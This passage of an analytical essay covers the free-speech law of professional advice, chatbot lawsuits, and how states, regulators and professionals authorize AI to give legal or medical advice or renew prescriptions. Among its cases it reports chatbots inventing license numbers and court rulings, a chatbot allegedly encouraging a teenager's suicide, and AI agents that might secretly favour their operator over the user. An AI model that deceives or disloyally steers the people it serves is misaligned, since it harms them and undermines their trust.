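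By 2018 several appeals courts had gone further and treated "professional speech" as a category with less protection. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a five-to-four decision. The case concerned a California law that required licensed pregnancy clinics to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost contraception and abortions, and unlicensed clinics to disclose that they had no license. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Court had never recognized professional speech as a separate category. He acknowledged two situations in which professionals get less protection. A state may require them to disclose uncontroversial facts about their own services, and it may regulate professional conduct even if the rule incidentally affects what they say.

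Informed consent is the standard example of a rule that regulates conduct but also affects speech. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Court let Pennsylvania require doctors to give women certain information before an abortion. Thomas distinguished that case because the doctors' words accompanied a medical procedure, whereas California's clinics had to post their notice whether or not anyone had a procedure. The constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, in *Conversion therapy and professional speech*, finds little to reconcile the two rulings except that opponents of abortion won both times.

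The *NIFLA* decision helped some people who give advice remotely. Texas had disciplined a veterinarian, Ronald Hines, for advising pet owners by email without examining their animals. A federal appeals court rejected his free speech claim in 2015 but ruled for him in 2024, after *NIFLA*. Hines had a license, but Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers to help New Yorkers answer debt-collection lawsuits. In September 2025 another appeals court agreed that New York's ban on unlicensed legal practice restricted the volunteers' speech, but it held that the ban was content-neutral and subject to intermediate scrutiny. That ruling is probably the closest precedent for a chatbot that advises tenants.

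### Chiles v. Salazar

A 2019 Colorado law forbids licensed mental health professionals to practice conversion therapy on minors. The law covers any practice or treatment that tries to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity, but it allows help with a gender transition and counseling that offers acceptance and support. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor and a Christian, challenged the law as it applied to her. *The First Amendment in Therapy* recounts that she emphasized that she only talked with clients and used no medication or physical treatments. Two lower courts held that Colorado was regulating professional conduct and affecting speech only incidentally.

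On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed them 8–1. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the law, as applied to Chiles's conversations, restricted speech based on viewpoint. The law let a counselor help a teenager accept an attraction, but not help one who wanted to be rid of it. *NIFLA*'s exception for conduct did not apply, because the counselor's words did not accompany a separate procedure. *The Counselor Will See You Now* describes the challenged conduct as "solely" speech between therapist and client.

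Colorado had argued that the words were themselves a treatment. According to the trade group NetChoice, which opposes many state internet laws, the majority answered that the First Amendment "is no word game" and relied on two older cases in which the government also described speech as conduct. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), a man wore a jacket with an obscene slogan against the draft. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is closer to professional advice. The plaintiffs wanted to teach a Kurdish militant group how to use international law peacefully, and a federal statute made it a crime to give such groups expert advice. The Court treated the lessons as speech and examined the ban closely but upheld it, so a state can successfully defend a restriction on advice even if the court rejects its claim that the advice is conduct.

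The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a more demanding standard to Colorado's law, rather than striking the law down itself (Howe, *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban*, 2026). That standard is strict scrutiny, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado will struggle to meet it, since Gorsuch said that a state may not "enforce orthodoxy in thought or speech" by restricting talk therapy, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026).

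The ruling leaves states free to regulate physical treatments and drugs. Chemerinsky contrasts it with *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), in which the Court deferred to Tennessee and upheld its ban on gender-affirming medical care for minors. He thinks the justices were choosing the policies they liked. That may be part of the explanation, but the different results also follow from the distinction between speech and conduct. Tennessee had restricted drugs and surgery, and nobody raised a free speech claim.

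Gorsuch also pointed to malpractice suits as a remedy for harmful professional speech. A patient suing for malpractice must show that the professional fell below the profession's standard of care and caused an injury by doing so, whereas Colorado could discipline a counselor without showing that she had hurt anyone. Chemerinsky objects that a state should be able to act before harm happens, and he argues that damages for speech raise the same constitutional problem, citing *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). That argument goes too far, since *Sullivan* made libel suits harder for public officials to win but did not abolish them. Still, a court order to pay for one's words also restricts speech, and the majority's preference for malpractice suits needs more explanation than Chemerinsky found in the opinion.

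Justice Elena Kagan joined the majority but wrote separately, with Justice Sonia Sotomayor, to say that a law restricting content without favoring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question." Colorado might, for example, have barred counselors from discussing sexual orientation with minors, whatever view they expressed. Chemerinsky points out that under existing law, courts usually apply strict scrutiny to restrictions on subject as well as viewpoint. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Court applied it to a town's size limits on political and directional signs. Kagan's approach would therefore reduce the protection of speech in general but save many licensing rules.

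Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, would let a state restrict speech that a professional uses to provide medical treatment, as long as the state is reasonably regulating the treatment. She warned that the majority had opened "a dangerous can of worms" for the regulation of medical care. Chemerinsky's example is a law that forbids therapists from advising patients to kill themselves. He concedes that such a law might well survive strict scrutiny, but notes that the Court was unmoved by evidence that conversion therapy is ineffective and harmful.

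### What Austin would make of the line

Austin held that every utterance is an act, so he would have rejected the question of whether a counselor's words are speech or conduct. Colorado could have cited him in its defense, but his account also applies to a protester who criticizes the president or a columnist who urges a boycott. If words lost their protection whenever they performed an act, the First Amendment would protect no speech. The Court therefore needs a way to separate the speech acts that the state may regulate freely from those it may not.

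Part of that distinction resembles Strawson's, between acts that take effect under an institution's rules and acts that need only be understood. The law treats a signed contract as something a person has done, and it can enforce the contract without approving or disapproving of any idea. In 1991 the Supreme Court let a source sue two newspapers that had promised to keep his name secret and then printed it. The promise was made in words and the newspapers wanted to publish the truth, but they had taken on the duty themselves.

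A prescription is conduct for a similar reason, since it gives a patient access to a drug that the pharmacist could not otherwise hand over. A federal appeals court separated prescribing from recommending in *Conant v. Walters* (2002), after the federal government threatened to take away doctors' right to prescribe controlled drugs if they recommended marijuana to patients. The court protected the recommendations but left the government free to punish doctors for prescribing marijuana, even though a doctor might use almost the same words for both.

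Perjury fits Strawson's distinction less neatly, because a witness can lie without changing anyone's rights. The law punishes her because she has sworn to tell the truth in a proceeding that depends on testimony. Threats and solicitation fit even less well, because the state may punish them even though they require no institution. Strawson's distinction explains why some words count as conduct in law, but it can't be the whole test.

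Therapy is closer to what Austin called a perlocutionary act, because a counselor cannot treat a client just by saying "I hereby treat you." If therapy changes a client, it does so through what the client hears, thinks and feels. This supports the majority, since changing people's minds is a main purpose of free speech. Jackson's side has a good reply, which is that a client seeks out a therapist because he trusts her expertise and may be in no state to argue, while this is seldom true of people listening to political speech.

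Free speech law treats the two meanings of "diagnose" differently. A state can decide whose diagnosis entitles a patient to sick pay, because that rule governs legal effects. Punishing a friend, or a company, for telling a man that his rash looks like shingles is harder to justify. Similarly, a court can allow only lawyers to file papers for someone else, but a ban on explaining to a tenant what the papers mean comes much closer to a restriction on speech.

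### Garcia v. Character Technologies

These cases all involved human speakers. An AI company that invokes the First Amendment must also show that the amendment protects what a model writes, and the best-known ruling on that question did not resolve it.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. She alleged that he had become addicted to Character.AI and fallen in love with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, whose replies he may have taken as encouragement to die. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case. According to the Free Speech Center, they argued that chatbots deserve First Amendment protection and that a ruling against them could have a "chilling effect" on the industry.

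On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage," because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She also allowed product liability claims over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not over the ideas or expressions in it.

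The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks Conway was plainly wrong on the first point, because stringing words together is speech. He says she could reasonably have asked who the speaker was. He also rejects her line between the app's defects and its expression, because nobody can discuss what is wrong with such an app without discussing what it does. His argument is convincing for a complaint that a character was too affectionate, but less so for a complaint about a missing button to report problems, which a company could add without changing any conversation.

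The example of the ants that trace a sentence in the sand helps separate Goldman's two questions. A city official who rakes the sand does not violate the ants' freedom of speech, but if the city fines people for reading the sentence, it violates the readers' freedom of speech. Conway's order can fit this view if it means that the companies had not yet identified anyone's expression, but then it is odd that she recognized the users' right to receive that expression.

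### Whose speech it would be

Users are the easiest holders of free speech rights to identify. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send back a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the readers' own rights, so the foreign publishers' rights did not matter. In 1976 the Court also let consumers challenge a Virginia rule that stopped pharmacists from advertising drug prices. Neither case required the Court to find a protected speaker, so people who read a chatbot's output should not need one either. This answers much of the argument by TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, that model outputs are not speech because they lack human intent and expressive purpose.

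But a right to receive information has limits. A patient's wish to hear from an impostor does not give the impostor a right to practice medicine. If a court decides that a law regulates professional conduct rather than speech, the listener's interest probably cannot change that. Goldman is also uncomfortable celebrating a listener's right when the listener was allegedly addicted to what he was hearing.

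The developer may also have a free speech claim to a chatbot's output. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the output can reflect the expressive choices of the chatbot's creators and users. It warns that without free speech protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology gives another example, a rule that chatbots may recognize only two genders. She compares the chatbot suits to a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors.

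The argument is strong for laws like those, because a company that decides how its model should handle politics or gender makes choices much like an editor's. It is weaker for a single unplanned sentence. For example, nobody at Character Technologies chose the invalid license number that Emilie, the "doctor of psychiatry," gave to Pennsylvania's investigator, so the company expressed very little through it.

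A company that claims a chatbot's words as its own speech also takes a legal risk. If ChatGPT's advice to a tenant is OpenAI's speech, it is hard for OpenAI to deny that it advised her. Goldman suggests that the defendants in *Garcia* may have emphasized listeners' rights to avoid saying whether they publish the chatbot's output. In its dispute with Nippon Life, OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a tool with no knowledge or intent, which also lets it avoid that question.

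The user of an AI system is sometimes clearly the speaker. Christopher Kohls made a parody campaign video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. He challenged a California law on deceptive election content, and a federal judge struck it down in August 2025. Kohls had chosen the message and posted it, so the court had a human speaker to protect. A patient who asks an AI for a diagnosis does not choose the answer in the same way.

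Defamation law, which lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation, suggests that courts can protect AI companies without first settling any of this. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he was embezzling from a gun-rights group. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, two days before the *Garcia* order, because she found neither negligence nor actual malice, the ABA Journal reports. Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is true, and the First Amendment requires public figures to prove it. OpenAI therefore benefited from a rule that the Supreme Court had made for newspapers, though the judge's finding on negligence also supported the ruling.

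In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free speech organization FIRE urged Conway to allow an immediate appeal of her order, arguing that early rulings on new media can become defaults for decades. The Supreme Court, for example, denied film First Amendment protection from 1915 until 1952. But according to midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*, *Garcia* has settled, along with similar suits in other states. Conway's order is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and other courts are free to disagree with it.

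### AI laws after Chiles

NetChoice has already linked *Chiles* to litigation over online speech and declared that the "labeling game" is over. An AI company could make the same argument against a state that calls chatbot advice "practice" or "treatment." The company's chances would depend a good deal on what the law forbids.

Bans on false professional titles are the safest from free speech challenges. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court protected a man who had lied about winning a medal, but the main opinion treated fraud, perjury and impersonating an official as different. States may also ban misleading commercial claims. California's AB 489 should therefore survive a challenge when it is applied to a chatbot on a health site that claims a license it doesn't have. A role-playing site has a better defense, since fiction is fully protected.

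A law that makes chatbots disclose that they are not licensed is open to a First Amendment challenge. In *NIFLA*, California lost over a similar notice for unlicensed clinics. The Court thought the state had shown only a hypothetical problem and that the notice, required in as many as 13 languages in some places, was burdensome. A state could now cite chatbots that invented license numbers as better evidence that people need the warning.

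Broad bans on unlicensed advice, including New York's bill S7263 and state bans on AI therapy, restrict advice on certain subjects but don't favor one answer over another. They therefore raise the question that Kagan left open. Chiles already had a license, so the Court did not have to decide whether a state may require one. Under the Upsolve decision, the bans would face intermediate scrutiny, and a state would have a reasonable chance of defending them. But a court that followed *Reed* could well apply strict scrutiny.

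A narrower rule could fare worse if it favors one answer to a medical question. Suppose a state bans chatbots from telling people to stop taking a prescribed drug but lets them say to continue. The ban would allow one view and forbid the other, much as Colorado's law did. The state might satisfy strict scrutiny with good evidence that stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous in a way that continuing them usually isn't. A legally safer rule would cover any advice to raise or lower a prescribed dose unless a licensed professional had reviewed it.

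Suits by injured people, such as Scott Winters, best fit the remedy that Gorsuch recommended. But malpractice law applies to professionals, and courts have been much more protective of publishers. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, eaten what they picked, and needed liver transplants. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. OpenAI would like ChatGPT to be treated like the encyclopedia, while Winters can argue that ChatGPT, unlike an encyclopedia, processed his medical records and told him to stay in his recliner.

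## Who can authorize an AI to advise, diagnose or prescribe

Even where the Constitution lets a state require a license, the state has to decide whether an AI system could meet the requirement. A legislature could allow it, or a regulator could approve a particular service. A licensed professional could sign what the system writes, or a customer could ask for the advice and accept the risk. These parties don't all have the same power to give permission, and who is responsible for a mistake depends on which of them gave it.

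### What a license does

A license to practice law or medicine is evidence of competence, because the holder has passed exams and usually trained under supervision. It also brings duties that most people don't have, such as keeping clients' secrets and putting their interests first. And it gives a board someone to discipline, which is an effective threat because a doctor who has spent ten years qualifying has a lot to lose.

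Licensing also keeps competitors out, which is a reason for some caution about a profession's own view of who is competent. North Carolina's dental board, which practicing dentists controlled, ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, and in 2015 the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust ruling against the board.

A language model can do well on licensing exams, but an exam samples only part of what a professional needs to know. Exams work for people because human abilities tend to occur together. A student who can answer hundreds of questions about drug interactions can almost certainly tell when she is reading the wrong patient's chart, so no board tests for that. A model may score higher than she does and still rely on the wrong chart. Developers also release new versions every few months, and a test of one version is weak evidence about the next. Regulators could address both problems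 by testing a system on the actual job and retesting it after each change. That is closer to how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices than to how states license doctors.

The duties fit the deployer better than the model. A clinic can keep its chatbot's records confidential, carry insurance and pay damages. The developer is often less able to do these things, since it may not know that its model is answering patients.

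Disciplinary measures also have to apply to a company. A regulator could protect patients quickly by suspending a model at every clinic that used it. But the threat of suspension gives the model no reason to be careful, at least if Butlin and Viebahn are right that nothing is good or bad for such systems. The company that earns money from the model does have a reason to avoid suspension. A workable license for an AI would therefore probably combine a test of the system with duties on whoever deploys it.

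### Therapy reserved for people

In some states, nobody can authorize an AI to provide therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Other lists differ, partly because the laws vary. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) lists six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental-health chatbots. It leaves out Colorado and Maine but includes Utah, whose 2025 law permits mental-health chatbots but requires companies to disclose that users are talking to an AI and restricts what those companies can do with users' data.

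The Illinois statute, also from 2025, bans AI from providing therapy to the public. Only licensed professionals may do so, and they may not let an AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions by itself, or detect clients' emotions. They may use AI to schedule appointments, send bills and keep session notes, as long as they take responsibility for the output. If the software records or transcribes a session, they need the client's written consent. An AI may also draft a treatment plan if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

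Nevada's law is stricter with clinicians, largely limiting them to using AI for administrative work. It also bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care. In California, State Senator Steve Padilla described a similar purpose for his 2026 bill. He wanted to let AI support clinicians and handle administration but not practice psychotherapy, according to *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026).

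Under a ban like Illinois's, the clinician's license is the only source of authority, and the AI itself has no permission that could be withdrawn. The clinician answers to her licensing board for anything she uses from the software, and a company that sells AI therapy directly to the public answers to the state. These rules are clear for clinicians but do less for the people they are meant to protect. Illinois exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, and the law may not cover someone who describes his despair to a general-purpose chatbot. The ban most restricts companies that openly call their product therapy, though these are not obviously the most dangerous companies.

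### When a professional signs

When a lawyer signs and files a brief that a model drafted, the brief is hers. The model needs no authority, because its draft has no legal effect until she adopts it. Her authority comes from her license, and she can refuse to sign any draft. She answers to the client and the court for errors, and if she signs carelessly, the court can punish her and her licensing authority can suspend her.

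The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the association approved on October 31, largely follow this model. They cover verifying AI-assisted work and accuracy in court submissions, and they group automated systems with nonlawyers and vendors, whose work a lawyer must supervise. This grouping fits the long-standing practice of letting a paralegal draft a contract that she could not lawfully draft on her own, provided a lawyer supervises her and takes responsibility for the result. The guidelines deal separately with "systems authorized to act," which are harder to fit into this practice because an agent may send a letter before any lawyer has read it. The association is a voluntary body, and New York's courts, not the association, discipline lawyers.

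The arrangement depends on the signer doing some checking. In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a case against the airline Avianca, and it invented several court rulings. Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca, who was, signed the papers as the court's rules required. LoDuca had not read any of the rulings. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

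In Austin's terms, a signature like LoDuca's is an abuse rather than a misfire, because the document still counts as filed. A signature can therefore continue to give documents legal effect after it has stopped protecting anyone.

A signature is a formality if the signer would not have noticed a serious error. That depends on how much time she has, whether she can see the material the system worked from, and whether she can refuse to sign without getting into trouble. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months using software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the figure is right, the doctors can't have exercised medical judgment on individual cases.

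Most cases are less obvious, and the rejection rate doesn't help much, because a lawyer who approves 99% of a model's drafts may be careless, or the drafts may be good. A better check is to slip in some drafts with known errors and see whether she catches them. Airport security agencies do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans.

If checking a draft takes as long as writing one, the firm saves nothing by using the model, so it has a reason to hurry the reviewer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who, like this reviewer, take the blame for a system they have little control over. Holding the reviewer responsible is fair only if the firm gives her enough time to check the draft.

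### Garfield.Law

In England and Wales, anyone may give legal advice, but the law reserves certain activities, including conducting litigation, for authorized people and firms. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms there, announced that it had authorized Garfield.Law, a firm built around an AI system. The system drafts letters and court documents to help small businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims process, which generally covers claims of up to £10,000.

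The regulator first asked the firm how it would check the quality of its work, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The system cannot suggest case law, because language models are prone to inventing it. It also needs the client's approval before it takes a step. Philip Young, the litigator who co-founded the firm, planned to check every output at first and only samples later.

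Named solicitors are accountable for what the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance like any other. The regulator can add conditions to the firm's authorization or revoke it, and can take separate action against the solicitors. Because the regulator authorized a company with accountable people in it, it did not have to decide whether software can be a lawyer.

This seems a good model where it fits. Once Young moves to sampling, he will be responsible for letters he has never read, as is a senior partner whose junior staff write hundreds a week. But the safeguards suit debt collection particularly well, because the creditor usually has an invoice and the legal argument is short. A system that could not cite case law would be much less useful to a tenant whose claim depended on what courts have said about broken boilers.

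### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone further by letting Doctronic, a telehealth company, use AI to renew prescriptions. A 2024 state law allows Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to temporarily waive particular rules so companies can test new technology. The office and the state's licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

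A patient confirms her identity and sends a photograph of her pill bottle or its label. The AI checks a national pharmacy database for a newer prescription, and she then answers questions about her condition, side effects, allergies and other medicines. The AI either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a doctor. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), she pays $4 and the service covers about 190 medicines. These include antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. The AI is not allowed to start a new treatment or change an existing one.

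The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is signed, despite its title. It permits Doctronic to use its AI to "authorize the renewal" of a resident's verified prescription. Separately, the licensing division promises not to take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice over these renewals.

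Both parts matter, because a promise not to punish Doctronic would not have made its renewals valid prescriptions that a pharmacist could fill. The permission is meant to make them valid, but it may not fully succeed, because federal law also limits prescribing to licensed practitioners and the agreement leaves federal law in force. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene.

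Under the agreement, the division also will not discipline a doctor who relies on the AI, has no direct contact with the patient and takes part in a renewal only as its "named prescriber." A prescription may carry a doctor's name even when no human has considered it, so the patient should not take the name as a sign that the doctor has checked anything.

Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring and running the service and must cover the state's losses from any claims. Patients keep all their rights to sue. Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The office can therefore withdraw the AI's permission much more easily than a state can revoke a doctor's license, which generally requires bringing charges and offering a hearing.

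#### The review phases and early results

Doctronic proposed to reduce human review in three phases. Doctors licensed in Utah would check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions went to a pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterward. After that, they would review only 5–10% of renewals each month. In practice, the thresholds apply separately to each group of medicines, according to Nonalgorithmic. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes a second phase in which the company would sample only 10% of cases. The service was still in its first phase seven months after it opened.

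In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information before approving, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. When the AI declined to renew, doctors agreed 69% of the time and thought it too cautious in the other 31%.

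These figures are encouraging but don't show that the AI could safely work alone. The doctors work for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The 97% figure favors the AI, because a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but apparently not the reverse. The doctors judged each case from information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a question it failed to ask. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, adds that agreement measures whether the system follows the protocol, not whether patients do better over time.

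Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would be reasonable, given how often doctors found it too cautious. But the results so far come from the more cautious system, so the company would need new results for a tuned version.

Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September and that the AI completed fewer than 600, according to later company data that reporters obtained. That is under 26%, far below the 72% in the earlier results. The two figures probably count different things, since many requests may fail before the AI makes a recommendation, for example because the drug isn't on the list.

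According to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. It also had no robust evidence of benefits, because Doctronic was to measure most of them later. An outside team had found that the system might be vulnerable to users who deliberately tried to trick it. The state has since started an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list, according to *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the state medical board.

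#### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the service. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, because a patient's doses, side effects and other drugs may have changed.

State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they wrote that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was approving every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. Having a doctor approve every renewal is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's worry about the later phases, in which the AI would send renewals before a doctor had seen them.

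Doctronic's proposal offers a better answer when it claims that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects every time might be more careful than the practice it replaces, even if it falls short of the ideal. The pilot doesn't test this, because it compares the AI with doctors who are reviewing its work, not with doctors handling refills as they normally do. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the AI or to their usual clinic could test it.

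The board's members have a professional interest in keeping refills for doctors, as North Carolina's dentists had in keeping teeth whitening for dentists. They also know more medicine than the five AI specialists who oversaw the program, none of whom is a doctor, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The state has since formed a working group with the board, which seems a sensible compromise. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

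#### Where the program stands

The original agreement ran for 12 months from signing and allowed one extension, so it expired in October 2026 unless the state extended it. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in November. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists three more pilots, by Legion Health, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems have signed on. Legion plans to renew some psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients, according to *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026).

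Yesil reports that Nolla is moving into initial prescriptions for acne, which is a bigger step than handling renewals. A doctor has already examined the patient and chosen the drug when an AI renews a prescription, but nobody has done this before an AI writes the first one. Even very good evidence that an AI can handle refills would do little to show that it can make that judgment.

### Proposals to change the law

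Utah has given Doctronic temporary permission for one task, without requiring its AI to qualify as a doctor. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that the state had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license." That is close to the truth in practice, but the permission is not legally a medical license.

Some legislators want a permanent rule. In January 2025 Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the Healthy Technology Act, a federal bill that would let an AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state involved authorizes it and the FDA approves or clears it. The bill would remove the doubt about whether federal law allows a program like Utah's. Requiring both permissions makes sense, since the FDA knows how to evaluate devices and states know how to oversee practitioners. But the bill doesn't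 specify who would be responsible for a bad prescription, so each state would have to decide that for itself. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. ABC News reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

Utah officials have sketched several long-term approaches for their medical board. One copies a doctor's career, with training that the FDA evaluates, a "digital residency" that the state monitors, and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. Another keeps the AI under a doctor's oversight. The residency is appealing because it would test the system on real patients before it worked alone. But unlike a doctor, the AI can be changed by its developer into a different system after the residency ends. Another of the state's approaches, which would monitor a system throughout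 its life, handles such changes better.

*日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진* (정, 2026) reports that Japan's government wants to set legal standards for using AI in work reserved for lawyers, tax accountants and other license holders, so that bans on unqualified people doing the work don't keep AI services out. A government council met for the first time on October 22 and planned to settle its principles by the end of the year. The government describes its aim as the best combination of humans and AI, which leaves open how much of the work a human would have to do.

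### What a customer can delegate

Ordinary delegation doesn't require a regulator's approval. A customer can tell a software agent to buy a sofa, much as she could send a friend. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains how agency law determines what such an agent may do. *Express* authority comes from the principal's instructions. *Implied* authority covers whatever else the agent can reasonably understand to be part of the job.

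In their example, a principal tells an agent to spend up to $100 to send a document overnight, so that it arrives by 10 a.m. A courier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. The principal didn't say which to use, so the agent has implied authority to choose, and can reasonably pick the courier, though it costs more, if the mail has been unreliable. If the agent spends $150, she has exceeded her authority and may have to pay the extra $50 herself.

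The last rule doesn't apply to software, which has no money of its own. The cost falls on the customer or on the company that supplied the agent, and there is little law on which of them should pay. Implied authority also gets harder to judge when circumstances change. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. If eggs were scarce that week, a sensible friend might have paid a high price or might have called first to ask.

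They also point out that a human agent owes loyalty to her principal, whereas an AI agent may favor the company that runs it. If a customer wants an item for less than $500 and the agent finds it at $450 and at $425, it might buy the $450 one because its operator has a deal with that seller, and the customer would never know. This problem would be more serious in medicine. A prescribing service could steer patients toward a drug whose maker paid it, the sort of conflict that a doctor's professional duties exist to prevent.

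Desai and Riedl's later article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), rejects applying agency law directly to software. It treats agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet," and looks to engineering to meet them, including software checks on what an agent may do and training that makes it loyal to the user. This seems the right approach to a purchase. Penalties work on human agents because humans want to avoid them, but a spending limit that the shop's software enforces works regardless of what the agent wants.

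Neither the law nor the engineering lets a principal delegate a power she doesn't have. Riedl and Desai write, "The principal's authority never supersedes the law." They were thinking of users with criminal plans, but the point also applies to licenses, so a software company without a medical license can't authorize its chatbot to prescribe.

People can't pass on every power they have. A woman may represent herself in court, and she may give her nephew a power of attorney to sell her house and sign contracts in her name. But unless he is a lawyer, he generally can't argue her case for her, even if she asks him to. For the same reason, if ChatGPT's work for Graciela Dela Torre in the Nippon Life case was the practice of law, her request did not make it lawful.

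A customer can withdraw the authority she has given her software at any time. She should also tell the businesses it has been dealing with, since they may otherwise be entitled to keep relying on its apparent authority. But she cannot waive a licensing rule, because it also protects others, including courts and future patients.

### OpenAI's usage policy

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI updated the rules for using its services. The rules forbid using its products, including ChatGPT, to provide tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional." The law firm Hooper Lundy says in *OpenAI Restricts Use of ChatGPT for Medical Advice* that the policy reinforces the distinction between health information from an AI and clinical guidance from a licensed professional. Some news outlets took the policy to mean that ChatGPT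 would stop answering medical questions. OpenAI denied this and said that the model's behavior had not changed.

The rule makes good sense when it puts the duty on a business that builds a symptom checker on OpenAI's model. The business advises its customers, knows what the product is for, and can hire a doctor. It can also tell whether a question about a dose comes from a nurse, a novelist or a patient, which OpenAI often can't.

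It works much less well for a man who asks ChatGPT about his own rash, because he isn't advising anyone. If the rule applies to him at all, he is supposed to involve a doctor before he relies on an answer that ChatGPT will give him anyway. Licensing laws put the duty on whoever gives the advice, but this reading would move that duty to the person who receives it. A drug wholesaler, by contrast, has to check that a pharmacy is licensed before shipping prescription drugs to it, and can't rely on the pharmacy's promise that it is.

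OpenAI could still close the account of a business that ignored the policy, or argue that the business should pay a patient's claim. But a private contract can't change whom a licensing statute covers. If a court decided that OpenAI practices medicine when ChatGPT diagnoses a user, the user's failure to consult a doctor would not give OpenAI a license, though it might reduce the damages the user could recover. A policy addressed to users would also be no defense under California's AB 489 if the chatbot claimed to be a doctor.

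## Confining acts to tool calls

A company can tell its chatbot not to give large refunds, but the instruction works only as long as the model follows it. The company has more control if the model has no way to pay anyone directly. Under this design, the model can change a booking or an account only by issuing a tool call. A separate program, called a gate, checks each call before other software carries it out, and either allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person.

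### An airline's refund tool

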